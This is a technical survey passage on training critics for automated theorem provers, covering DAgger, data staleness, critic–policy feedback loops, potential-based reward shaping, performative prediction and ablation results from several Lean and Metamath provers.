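One remedy is to train on states that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyzed how well this works in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions.

When a program trains only on an expert's runs, small errors compound, because one mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. A program with an error rate of ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if errors did not compound. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. An error rate of 1% leads to about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps, rather than 0.2.

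Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy on the whole collection.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies performs well on the states it visits. Its extra cost compared with the expert grows in proportion to u · T · ε, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the collected states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

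In a kart-racing game, training a program on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce how often it fell off the track. The laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that learned only from the expert often got stuck against one. Programs that trained on states they had reached themselves eventually learned to get free.

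The first step of DAgger also applies to critics. A critic needs training examples from the searches it will guide, including dead ends, for the same reason that the kart program needed examples from near the edge of the track.

DAgger's second step relies on an expert who knows the right action in every state, and critic training has no such expert. Nobody can look up the right score for an unproved goal, and one failed search doesn't determine it. Repeated attempts give a better estimate but take a lot of compute. If the prover has a 5% chance of proving a goal on each attempt, 16 independent attempts all fail 44% of the time.

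The third step can even do harm, because a critic's labels go out of date as the prover changes, whereas an expert's advice about a state stays correct and is worth keeping. Suppose the prover's success rate on a goal rises from 10% to 25%, 40%, 55% and 70% over five rounds. A critic that trains equally on all five rounds learns to predict the average, 40%, although the current rate is 70%. The limited queue of Lample and colleagues reduces this problem, but it also discards old examples of states that rarely come up.

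Mistakes are also harder to recover from in a proof than on a racetrack. An expert driver can steer back from the edge, which keeps u small. No expert can prove a goal that a bad tactic has made unprovable, so for a prover that can't backtrack, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than T²ε. A tree search can return to an earlier state, so it loses only the search budget it used on the dead end. Ross and colleagues expected similar methods to work with estimates of future cost, which are closer to a critic's scores, but left this to future work.

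### How far one prover's policy moved

How quickly a fixed critic goes out of date depends on how far the policy moves. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average length of the proofs its Lean prover found rose from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round of expert iteration to 16.7 in a later one. Most proofs in the earlier round had between 6 and 12 tactics, and some in the later round had more than 30.

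The tactics themselves changed much less. The share with at most ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) fell by about 2.3 percentage points, while tactics of 11 to 50 tokens became slightly more common. Xin and colleagues stress that the policy kept using tactics of many lengths, whereas reinforcement learning often narrows a model's output to a few patterns.

BFS-Prover has no critic and orders its search by the policy's own probabilities, so these figures measure only the distribution shift, not its effect on a critic. The shift would matter for a critic that predicts the number of steps left. After training on the earlier round, such a critic would have seen few states more than 12 steps from the end of a proof, but many proofs in the later round start from such states.

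Part of the increase in average proof length has little to do with the policy. The prover started with about 900,000 statements without proofs and dropped those it solved in each round, so later rounds had harder problems. This would have made the average proof longer even if the policy hadn't changed. A critic has to handle both the harder problems and the changed policy, but only the second reflects how far the policy moved. REAP avoids this problem by comparing early and late proofs of the same theorems, and in that comparison the later proofs were shorter.

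The figures for both provers cover only finished proofs. Most states in a search are not part of a finished proof, so the figures don't show how those states changed.

### Stale data and stale critics

Work on large language models uses "staleness" for a different problem. In asynchronous training, as in the online training of provers, a model often learns from stale rollout data, meaning attempts by an older version of itself. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) studied this on mathematics problems, where the reward came from a fixed rule that checked the final answers rather than from a learned score.

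One experiment varied the maximum age of the training data, measured in training steps, and tested the models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 42.0% with fresh data and 23.3% with data up to four steps old. A modified training method raised the score with data up to four steps old to 42.2%, but reached only 36.9% with no age limit. Each setting was run only once, and without the modification, data up to eight steps old did better (35.7%) than data up to four steps old, so the exact figures are noisy.

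The modification keeps each update close to a recent version of the model rather than the version that generated the data. It also weights each example by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. For example, a step whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 counts double.

These weights help much less with a critic's data. If a proof has ten tactics and each has become twice as likely, the successful attempt gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a single example can dominate the critic's estimate. Weighting also can't provide outcomes for states that no old attempt reached.

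Stale data and a stale critic can also occur separately. A prover might train its policy only on proofs from the last minute while using a critic from weeks ago to choose which states to expand. A critic updated a moment ago may have learned from searches that started an hour earlier. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the age of training data into the time an attempt takes to generate and the time it then waits for use. Its method for rejecting outdated attempts improved results on mathematical reasoning and kept most of the speed of asynchronous training. The same two delays affect the critic's examples in HyperTree Proof Search. Filtering by age could remove the oldest of those examples, but it would not help a critic that no longer trains, because its scores stay the same however fresh the policy's data is.

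## Theory: feedback loops between critic and policy

Retraining a critic on recent searches keeps its training data current as the policy changes, but the critic's own scores helped determine which proof states those searches explored. An error in the scores can therefore distort the data that should correct it.

Two feedback loops can arise whenever a critic steers the search. In one, a low score keeps the search away from a provable goal. In the other, the critic learns from its own high scores for a goal that has no proof. A third loop requires training that rewards the policy for high critic scores, so the policy learns to reach states that the critic overrates.

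### Neglect

Suppose a goal has a proof three tactics long, but the critic scores it at 0.02. In HyperTree Proof Search, the tactic that leads to this goal competes with one other tactic, whose average value stays at 0.4. The policy gives the first tactic a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, and the exploration constant c is 1. The search tries the first tactic once, expands the goal without finishing the proof, and records a value of 0.02. The selection rule then won't choose that tactic again until the parent goal has had 91 visits. If the critic had scored the goal at 0.35, the search would have returned to it after 23 visits.

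Many parent goals never get 91 visits within a search's budget, and the neglected goal may get too few visits to become a training example. The search also avoids other goals produced by the same tactic. If a tactic leaves this goal and an easy one scored at 0.9, the product rule values the tactic at only 0.018.

A critic can also learn the low score as a fact. Suppose its target is 1 if the search proved the goal and 0 if it didn't, as in the "hard" targets that Lample and colleagues tested. The critic then learns the success rate, which depends on the score. Say the search proves the goal in 2% of attempts when the score is 0.05 or lower and in 60% when it is 0.3 or higher, with a straight line in between. In each round, the new score is the success rate that the old score produced:

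| Starting score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.164 | 0.283 | 0.562 | 0.60 |

Two critics that start out nearly identical end up 58 points apart, and by then both predict correctly. The goal scored at 0.02 gets a proof in only 2% of attempts because its low score means it is searched so little. Comparing the critic's predictions with the results of its own searches would therefore reveal no error.

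Several things can break the loop. Because the critic is a neural network, proofs of similar goals may raise its score for a neglected one, and the policy may become more likely to propose the tactic that leads to that goal. More exploration also helps. With c at 10 instead of 1, the search in the first example returns after 22 visits rather than 91, so the random settings of HyperTree Proof Search make it return to some neglected goals. But most goals with low scores deserve them, so much of the extra exploration is wasted.

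### Self-trained optimism

HyperTree Proof Search computes the critic's training target for an unsolved goal partly from the critic's own scores for the undecided leaves below it, which are goals the search has neither solved nor found invalid. A simple model shows how long an error in the critic's scores can persist when it is trained this way.

Take an unprovable goal with a score of v. Suppose that a fraction λ of the visits to it end at undecided leaves, which the critic also scores at v, and that the rest end at invalid goals and return 0. The average, which becomes the next target, is

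λ · v + (1 − λ) · 0 = λv.

Each round of retraining shrinks the score to λ times its previous value, so after k rounds it is λᵏ times the original. The next table starts from a score of 0.8.

| λ | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 50 rounds | Rounds until the score is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.004 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 207 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | never |

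At λ = 1, the critic's target for the goal equals its own score, whether that score is 0.8 or 0.3. The critic therefore predicts its targets perfectly, and the training loss does not show whether the score is wrong.

Goals that always allow another legal rewrite, such as the impossible goal 2 + x = 5, are close to this extreme. Lample and colleagues delete any tactic that leads back to an earlier goal on the same path, which stops the prover from swapping the two terms back and forth. But the prover can still add 1 to both sides to get 3 + x = 6, then 4 + x = 7, and so on. Each of these goals is new, so some leaf always remains undecided. By contrast, dead ends where the proof assistant soon rejects every tactic have a low λ and lose their high scores within a few rounds.

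Deleting tactics that lead to invalid goals can raise λ further, because it also removes the zeros recorded for those tactics. The goal's target then comes from the best surviving tactic, whose visits are more likely to have ended at undecided leaves.

The model leaves out several things that matter in a real prover:

- The leaves needn't have the same score as the goal. A search tends to pick out overrated states, so the leaves it reaches may score higher. If they score 10% higher and λ is 0.95, the goal's score grows by 4.5% per round, from 0.5 to 0.78 after ten rounds.
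- Discounting works in the opposite direction. If searches use the four discount factors of HyperTree Proof Search (0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1) equally often, and the leaves are one step below the goal, the score falls by about 9% per round even at λ = 1. The same discount lowers the scores of provable goals that the search hasn't finished.
- Training on one goal changes the scores of others. Zeros from invalid goals may lower the score of an undecided goal that resembles them, and proofs of similar-looking goals may raise it.
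- The critic doesn't fit its targets exactly, λ changes as the policy changes, and the training queue mixes targets from several versions of the critic.

The same arithmetic can give a provable goal a score far above the chance that a search proves it. Suppose 98% of searches leave the goal undecided, 1% prove it and 1% mark it as invalid. The targets are then v, 1 and 0, and the score v settles at 0.5, where v = 0.98v + 0.01. The critic has learned the share of proofs among the searches that reached a verdict.

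Setting the target to 0 for every undecided goal would remove this optimism, and the goal would get a score of 0.01. That score is the right success rate for the current search, but it also causes the prover to search the goal less, which is how neglect starts. Choosing a target that weakens one loop therefore strengthens the other.

### Paid drift

A badly designed reward for progress can cause problems even without a learned critic. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

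A prover can collect reward by repeating steps that cancel out. Suppose one tactic rewrites a goal so that the critic's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and another undoes the rewrite. If training rewards increases in the score but doesn't penalize decreases, the prover gains 0.2 each time it applies the pair, without making progress on the proof.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add such payments safely. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. The critic's score can serve as the potential. If a step leads from s to s′, the extra reward without discounting is

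Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(With discounting, the discount factor multiplies Φ(s′).) A fall in the score now costs as much as the corresponding rise earned, so the round trip pays 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Over an attempt that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, all the intermediate scores cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The policy cannot change Φ(s₀), because the theorem determines s₀. If Φ(s_T) is also the same for every attempt, shaping changes all returns by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, however wrong the critic is. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward that depends only on single steps may make a worse policy optimal.

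The guarantee requires a potential of zero in all terminal states, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. This condition is easy to overlook in theorem proving. Suppose a prover passes through states with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and then runs out of time. It has earned 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 in shaping reward without finding a proof. Setting the potential to zero at the timeout adds −0.9, which brings the total to −0.2.

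The difference can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose a finished proof earns 1 and has a potential of zero, so a proof that starts from a score of 0.2 gives a total reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. One tactic always leads to a timeout at a score of 0.9. Another leads to a proof in 60% of attempts and to a timeout at a score of 0.2 in the rest.

| Tactic | Proofs | Average return, timed-out states keep their score | Average return, final potential set to zero |
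|---|---|---|---|
| Always ends at a score of 0.9 | 0% | **0.70** | −0.20 |
| Often finds a proof | 60% | 0.48 | **0.40** |

If timed-out states keep their scores, training favors the tactic that never proves anything. This mistake is easy to make, because the last tactic state before a timeout looks like any other unfinished proof, and the critic will score it like one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a learned potential won't necessarily be zero at the end, so the programmer has to set it to zero. Discounting doesn't solve the problem for proofs of ordinary length. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the final potential enters the return multiplied by the discount factor to the power of T, the number of steps. With a factor of 0.99 and 20 steps, 82% of the final potential remains.

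With correct shaping, the remaining rewards from any state s during an attempt add up to R − Φ(s), the checked outcome minus the critic's score, just as when the critic's score is used as a baseline. So if training uses the returns of whole attempts, shaping only changes the noise. It makes a larger difference when training uses returns over just a few steps, since a good potential Φ then provides information about the distant outcome. A bad potential can slow learning considerably, because shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy but not to help training find it quickly.

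### When the critic changes during an attempt

The cancellation above assumes that Φ stays fixed, while a co-trained critic keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that shaping still works if each state keeps the potential it had when the learner arrived there. For a step that reaches s′ at time t′ from a state s reached at time t, the extra reward is

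Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

As before, each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so only the first potential remains. The potential doesn't have to converge, as Devlin and Kudenko illustrated with potentials that changed at random throughout training.

The terms no longer cancel if the critic changes partway through an attempt and both terms of each step are computed with whichever critic is newest at that moment. A programmer might still choose this method because it seems more accurate. Suppose a prover starts in a state scored at 0.2 and reaches a dead end that the current critic scores at 0.8. A new critic then scores the dead end at 0.3. The attempt times out, and the final potential is correctly set to zero.

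| | First step | Timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps its score from arrival | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Newest critic scores both ends of each step | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | **0.3** |

The prover gained the old score but lost only the new one, so it keeps a surplus of 0.5, the amount by which the score fell. In general, the surplus is the sum of all such drops along the attempt, minus any increases. Drops are common for overrated dead ends, because retraining lowers their scores once enough searches have failed there. The policy therefore gets extra reward for passing through overrated states whose scores retraining will soon lower. The surplus disappears if the critic is updated only between attempts.

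Updating the rewards of stored attempts raises a similar issue, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to do it. Recomputing only the arrival score with a newer critic, while keeping the old departure score, breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores for every step with one critic preserves it, but each new critic gives the policy a somewhat different learning problem. Bahrpeyma also urges caution when the potential depends on the learner's own weights, as a co-trained critic's score does. The guarantee then covers an enlarged problem that includes those weights, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

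### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. In its introductory example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper examines when repeated retraining leads to a stable model, meaning one that doesn't change when retrained on the data it produces.

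If θ stands for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, each round of retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ) for the previous θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε** is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the weights of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε · d. (The difference between two data distributions is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples to turn one into the other.)
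- **β** limits how abruptly the loss changes. Its slope with respect to the weights changes by at most β for each unit of change in the weights or in the data.
- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. It has to be above zero, which makes the loss a bowl with one lowest point.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

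Both loops in the steering route fit this framework if the critic scores only one goal and uses squared error. Its only weight is then the score v, both γ and β equal 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. In self-trained optimism the next target is λv, so ε equals λ. The theorem then guarantees that the score converges for any λ below 1 but doesn't guarantee it at λ = 1, which matches the simple model. In the example of neglect, raising the score from 0.05 to 0.3 lifted the success rate from 2% to 60%, so ε is 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and retraining had two different end points.

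Retraining may also never converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A prover could behave like this if it spent most of its search time on theorems with low critic scores. Once it proved such a theorem, the theorem's score would rise, the prover would spend less time on it, and its attempts would start to fail again.

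### A stable critic can be wrong

Convergence means only that the critic fits the data from its own searches, as the score of 0.02 did for the neglected goal, so it is not evidence that the critic scores goals accurately.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models lie close to the best ones under some conditions, but the allowed distance can be so large that the bound is uninformative. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case where the stable model is the worst possible one. A numerical version has a single weight θ between −1 and 1, a loss of θ²/2 − θz, and data z that always equal 0.8θ. Here γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.8, so retraining is guaranteed to converge. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.8, then to 0.64, and eventually to 0. Each round lowers the loss on the previous round's data, but the loss on the data that each new model produces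 is −0.3θ², which rises from −0.3 to −0.19 and eventually to 0, its highest value.

Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether they make sense outside it. They propose predicting how a new model will change the data and minimizing the loss with that change included. Even this would be the wrong objective for a theorem prover, because a critic that steered every search into dead ends and scored every goal at 0 would make perfect predictions.

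Neural critics don't meet the assumptions of the convergence theorem. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, gives different weights but the same output, so the loss has several equally low minima and can't be strongly convex. The data can also change abruptly. Because the search picks the tactic with the highest selection score, a tiny change in the critic may send it down another branch, and then no finite ε bounds the change in the data. Random search settings smooth this out somewhat. Finally, the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but in a prover the same critic produces different data after the policy changes.

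Real provers also don't retrain to the lowest loss in each round; they take small gradient steps. But according to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), repeated gradient steps can fail to reach a stable point, whatever their size, if the loss lacks the required curvature or ε is at least γ/β. A neural critic may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Critics that learn faster than policies

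Another line of theory includes the policy by studying actor-critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) and a critic learn at the same time and the critic's estimates guide the policy's updates. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved convergence results for methods in which the two learn at different speeds. The critic takes larger steps, and the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's shrinks towards zero. If the critic's step size at update k is 1/k^0.6 and the policy's is 1/k, the policy's steps are a hundredth the size of the critic's after 100,000 updates. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to keep up with it.

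The difference in speed between the critic and the policy seems to matter more than which one is faster. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the speeds and proves convergence for a table-based version, which stores a separate value for every state. In its experiments, the reversed method performed about as well as the usual one.

Konda and Tsitsiklis's critic is linear, meaning that it multiplies fixed features of a state by learned weights and adds up the results. The features should also match the way the policy is parameterized. A language model that reads a goal as text and learns its own features is a very different critic. In HyperTree Proof Search, the policy and critic also don't learn at separate speeds, since they share all their weights and train at the same constant learning rate. Konda and Tsitsiklis's method improves the policy by following an approximate gradient,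 so even where it converges, it may stop at a policy that small changes can't improve but that is far from the best.

### A crossed test for drift

Without a guarantee, one has to measure whether a rising score reflects progress. The critic and the policy both change between measurements, so the current critic's average score on the current policy's states isn't enough. A crossed test separates the effects of the two changes by scoring states from one round of training with the critic from another. Perdomo and colleagues use the same idea when they define "decoupled" risk as one model's loss on data that a different model produces.

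The test needs saved copies of the policy and critic from several rounds and a fixed set of theorems. It could work as follows:

1. Let the policy from round i attempt each theorem and keep one state per attempt, such as the one after five tactics. A fixed rule of this kind stops the critic from influencing which states count.
2. Score these states with the critic from round j.
3. Run the complete prover from round j on the same states, and record how often it finishes a checked proof.

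The third step uses the prover from round j because a critic predicts the success of the prover it trained with. A new critic should give higher scores to old states if the new prover can finish more of them.

The next table shows invented results for an early and a late round. Each cell gives the average score, followed by the share of states from which the prover reached a checked proof.

| What happened | Early states, early critic | Late states, early critic | Early states, late critic | Late states, late critic |
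|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prover improved | 0.30 / 30% | 0.45 / 44% | 0.50 / 51% | 0.60 / 60% |
| The policy moved to overrated states | 0.30 / 30% | **0.60 / 29%** | 0.31 / 31% | **0.60 / 31%** |
| The critic's scores rose everywhere | 0.30 / 30% | 0.31 / 30% | **0.59 / 31%** | **0.60 / 31%** |
| The policy moved, but retraining corrected the critic | 0.30 / 30% | **0.60 / 29%** | 0.31 / 31% | 0.32 / 31% |

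A training log that records only each round's critic on its own policy's states would contain the first and last numbers of each row. In the first three rows, the average score rises from 0.30 to 0.60. A reader could tell from the log's proof rates that something is wrong in the second and third rows, but not whether the policy or the critic is responsible. The crossed cells show which one changed, and therefore what to fix. If the policy has moved to overrated states, more failed attempts from those states should be added to the critic's training data. If scores have risen everywhere, the targets should be checked. In the last row, the log would look normal, although using the early critic to reward the late policy would have been dangerous.

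Proof attempts take much more compute than scoring states. With 200 states per cell, a measured proof rate of 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test can easily distinguish 31% from 60% but not from 30%. The four cells in the table take 800 proof searches, while crossing ten rounds with ten critics would take 20,000.

The test can also miss neglected goals, because a policy trained on the critic's searches may rarely reach them. Finding them requires a separate random sample of the goals that the search generated but hardly visited. The prover should then attempt the sampled goals with the critic switched off, since a search guided by the same critic could neglect their subgoals too.

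## Controlled experiments in theorem provers

Lample and colleagues ran the most useful controlled experiments on the critic's role in training in 2022. They retrained HyperTree Proof Search many times, changing one component per run. They ran most of these comparisons in Metamath and Equations because Lean requires more compute. The models were small by current standards (440 to 600 million parameters), and each run used 48 GPUs.

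For Metamath, the score is the share of about 1,000 validation theorems that the trained prover proves in at least one of eight attempts. The prover practised on these theorems during training without seeing their proofs. A separate test set contains theorems it never practised on. For Equations, the score is the share of 160 identities that the prover solved at least once during training, so each identity counts for 0.6 percentage points. Each setting had a single run, so a gap of a few identities may be due to chance.

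### How often the models are refreshed

In Equations, the provers fetched a new model every five minutes, every hour, every six hours or never. With more frequent updates, the success rate rose faster and ended higher. The Metamath experiment compared only regular updates with none. The fixed model stalled at 66% of the validation theorems, while online training passed 74% after seven days and was still improving. Both had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the gap.

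This comparison can't separate the harm done by a stale critic from the harm done by a stale policy, because the two share weights and every refresh replaced both. A prover that waits six hours for a new model searches with an old critic and an old policy, and the old policy proposes worse tactics and finds fewer proofs to learn from. The runs without any refresh had no trained critic that could go stale.

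Testing the effect of a stale critic would require refreshing the policy every five minutes but the critic only every six hours. If the two share weights, this means keeping an older copy of the network just for scoring.

### Critic targets

A second set of runs compared training the critic on soft targets, training it on hard targets, and using no critic. For undecided goals, soft targets are the search's average value, and hard targets are always 0. In the runs with no critic, the model had no critic training, and the search gave every undecided leaf a value of 0.5.

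| Critic | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% (125 identities) |
| Hard targets | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% (101) |
| None | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% (105) |

The prover proved 20 more identities with a soft-target critic than with no critic, and four fewer with a hard-target critic than with no critic. The 24-identity gap between soft and hard targets is much firmer evidence than the four-identity gap between hard targets and no critic, which comes from a single run.

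A bad critic could do worse than none, though. Without a critic, the search still uses information from solved and invalid goals, and the product rule favors tactics that leave fewer open goals (0.5 for one goal, 0.25 for two). If two tactics each leave one open goal, the policy determines which is tried first, but a bad critic overrides that ordering.

Suppose the policy gives each of two tactics a probability of 0.5. One leads to a provable goal that needs 15 more steps, and the other to a dead end that resembles easy goals. Without a critic, the search divides 100 visits evenly between them. In the training data for a critic with hard targets, most searches on goals like the first ran out of budget, so the critic might score that goal at 0.05 and the dead end at 0.5. If these values don't change and the exploration constant is 1, the right tactic gets only about 9 of the 100 visits.

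Hard targets did little damage on Metamath. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that fewer of the goals labeled zero were actually provable there than in Equations. The starting model could already prove 61% of the Metamath validation theorems in eight attempts. In Equations, it never proved more than 36% of the identities, and some of the first proofs took more than 100 steps, so early searches probably left many provable goals undecided.

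The comparison is also confounded because the critic and policy share weights, so bad critic targets could have harmed the policy directly, regardless of their effect on the search. A run that trains the critic without using its scores during search would separate the two effects.

Another ablation used fixed search settings instead of random ones, so the amount of exploration did not vary. In Equations, the prover solved 118 identities with fixed settings and 125 with random ones. On Metamath, fixed settings raised its score by 1.2 points on the validation theorems and lowered it by 1.2 points on the test theorems. Varied exploration may therefore have led the prover to some goals in Equations that it would otherwise have neglected, but the evidence is weak.

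### What the policy imitates

The choice of training data for the policy made the largest difference. In the first row below, the policy learns to match how strongly the search favored each tactic, while in the other rows it learns only from finished proofs.

| The policy learns from | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's preferences | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
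| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| The smallest proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| The smallest proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

The difference between the first and third rows is doubtful evidence of drift. The search's preferences depend partly on the critic's scores, so the critic's errors could have passed into the policy and ruined it. But in Equations, the policy in the second row did exactly as badly, even though it learned only from proofs that the checker had accepted.

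A simpler explanation is that the policy learns from long, roundabout proofs. Many rules in Equations work in both directions. One of them turns A into A + B − B, so a search that finds a short proof will often contain many longer versions of it. Suppose ten tactics at a goal lead to a proof, one directly and nine by a detour. A policy that learns from all ten equally gives the direct tactic a probability of 10%. If a short proof needs five such choices in a row, the policy picks the direct tactic every time in only one of 100,000 tries, on average. The detours also lead to proofs, but the prover may run out of budget before it finishes them.

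On Metamath's validation theorems, imitating the search scored 17 points below learning from the smallest proof. Learning from all proofs scored 11.2 points below learning from the smallest proof, and neither method uses the critic's scores in the policy's targets. Critic errors in the targets could therefore explain at most the remaining 5.8 points, which may have other causes because the search's preferences also include tactics from failed searches. On the test theorems, the corresponding gap is 0.4 points.

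The tie in Equations doesn't rule out a problem with the critic either. A score of 37.5% is 60 identities, and a model with no online training solved up to 57. Both methods had therefore learned almost nothing, so they would have tied even if they failed for different reasons. A better test would train the policy to imitate the search's preferences with the critic switched off.

### Bias in the critic's training data

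*CARTS* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) examines the way researchers collect negative examples as a possible source of critic errors. A common method takes a state from a human proof, labels the human's tactic correct, and labels a language model's alternatives wrong, even if they also work. If the human wrote `intro h`, which introduces a hypothesis and names it h, then `intro H` is labelled wrong although only the name differs. Negatives also outnumber positives, by about five to one in one of the paper's datasets. In addition, the proofs come from libraries, while the prover will face competition problems.

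Their remedy begins by discarding any negative whose resulting state looks too similar to the state after the human's tactic, as judged by a text-comparison model. The critic then learns from pairs, in what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model. If V₊ and V₋ are its scores for the right and wrong tactic, training raises

e^V₊ / (e^V₊ + e^V₋),

the modeled probability that the first is better. With scores of 2 and 1, this is 73%. A pair contains one tactic of each kind, which removes the imbalance, and the critic only has to rank the human's tactic higher, without calling the other one worthless. During search, the method averages the critic's score with the share of proposed tactics that Lean accepts. If the critic gives 0.9 but Lean accepts only 16 of 64 tactics, the value falls to 0.575.

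Yang and colleagues compared this kind of training with training on the usual yes-or-no labels, using three language models. All three trained on Mathlib proofs, and the second test used proofs from other Lean projects on GitHub. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Accuracy on Mathlib | Accuracy on other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 63–67% | 51–52% |
| Pairs | 77–78% | 55–56% |

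Part of the advantage may come from the test, because picking the better of two tactics for one state is easier than judging each tactic alone. Discarding suspicious negatives added only 0.3 points.

The second column is more relevant to distribution shift. On proofs from unfamiliar projects, critics trained on yes-or-no labels were close to guessing, and pairwise training helped only a little. A critic can therefore lose most of its ability to tell good tactics from bad even when the task stays the same. However, this shift is between collections of human proofs, so the results don't show what happens as a policy trains.

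For the proof searches, the critic learned from both collections and then guided three policies on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 competition-style test problems. The next table compares this critic-guided search with the same kind of tree search using a simple bonus for reaching new states, and with the full method, which also favors varied tactics.

| Policy | Bonus for new states | Improved critic | Full method |
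|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-1.8B | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| StepProver | 114 | 113 | 121 |

The improved critic made almost no difference by itself. With StepProver, the strongest of the three policies, plain best-first search solved 119 problems, more than either of the first two methods. Each method had only one attempt per problem, so gaps of one to three problems mean little. The evidence that the data was biased is convincing, but there is no clear sign that correcting the bias in the critic led to more proofs.

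*MPS-Prover* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes another bias, in which a critic can come to favor broadly useful tactics even where they make no progress, because they appear in so many successful proofs. One such tactic is `simp_all`, which simplifies the goal and hypotheses. The search then repeats similar steps or reaches a dead end by simplifying.

They left the critic as it was and gave it less control over the search. At each step, the search keeps up to four states. The critic chooses one, and three hand-written rules choose the others:

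- the state reached by the most promising type of tactic, according to a table of scores from human experts
- the state with the fewest separate cases
- the state with the shortest text.

With about the same compute, this search solved 165 miniF2F problems, compared with 162 for a search guided only by the critic. On problems that both solved, the critic-only search found longer proofs with less varied tactics, which fits the diagnosis.

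With a larger budget, the full system solved 177 problems. When a random choice replaced any one of the rules meant to correct the critic, the total fell to between 172 and 174. Replacing the critic had a larger effect, reducing the total to 164.

### Provers without a critic

BFS-Prover scores unfinished proofs without a critic. If a path has L tactics to which the policy gave probabilities p₁ to p_L, its score is

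(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L^α,

where α sets how much the search tolerates long paths. Take a path of two tactics with probabilities of 0.5 and a path of six with probabilities of 0.7. With α = 0, the scores are −1.39 and −2.14, so the short path comes first. With α = 0.5, they are −0.98 and −0.87, and the long one does.

Xin and colleagues report that this search solved 70.8% of miniF2F, more than two provers that had critics. HunyuanProver solved 68.4%, and *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) solved 65.9% while generating about twice as many tactics. Xin and colleagues also say that a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls, because the prover has to score every state as well as propose tactics for it.

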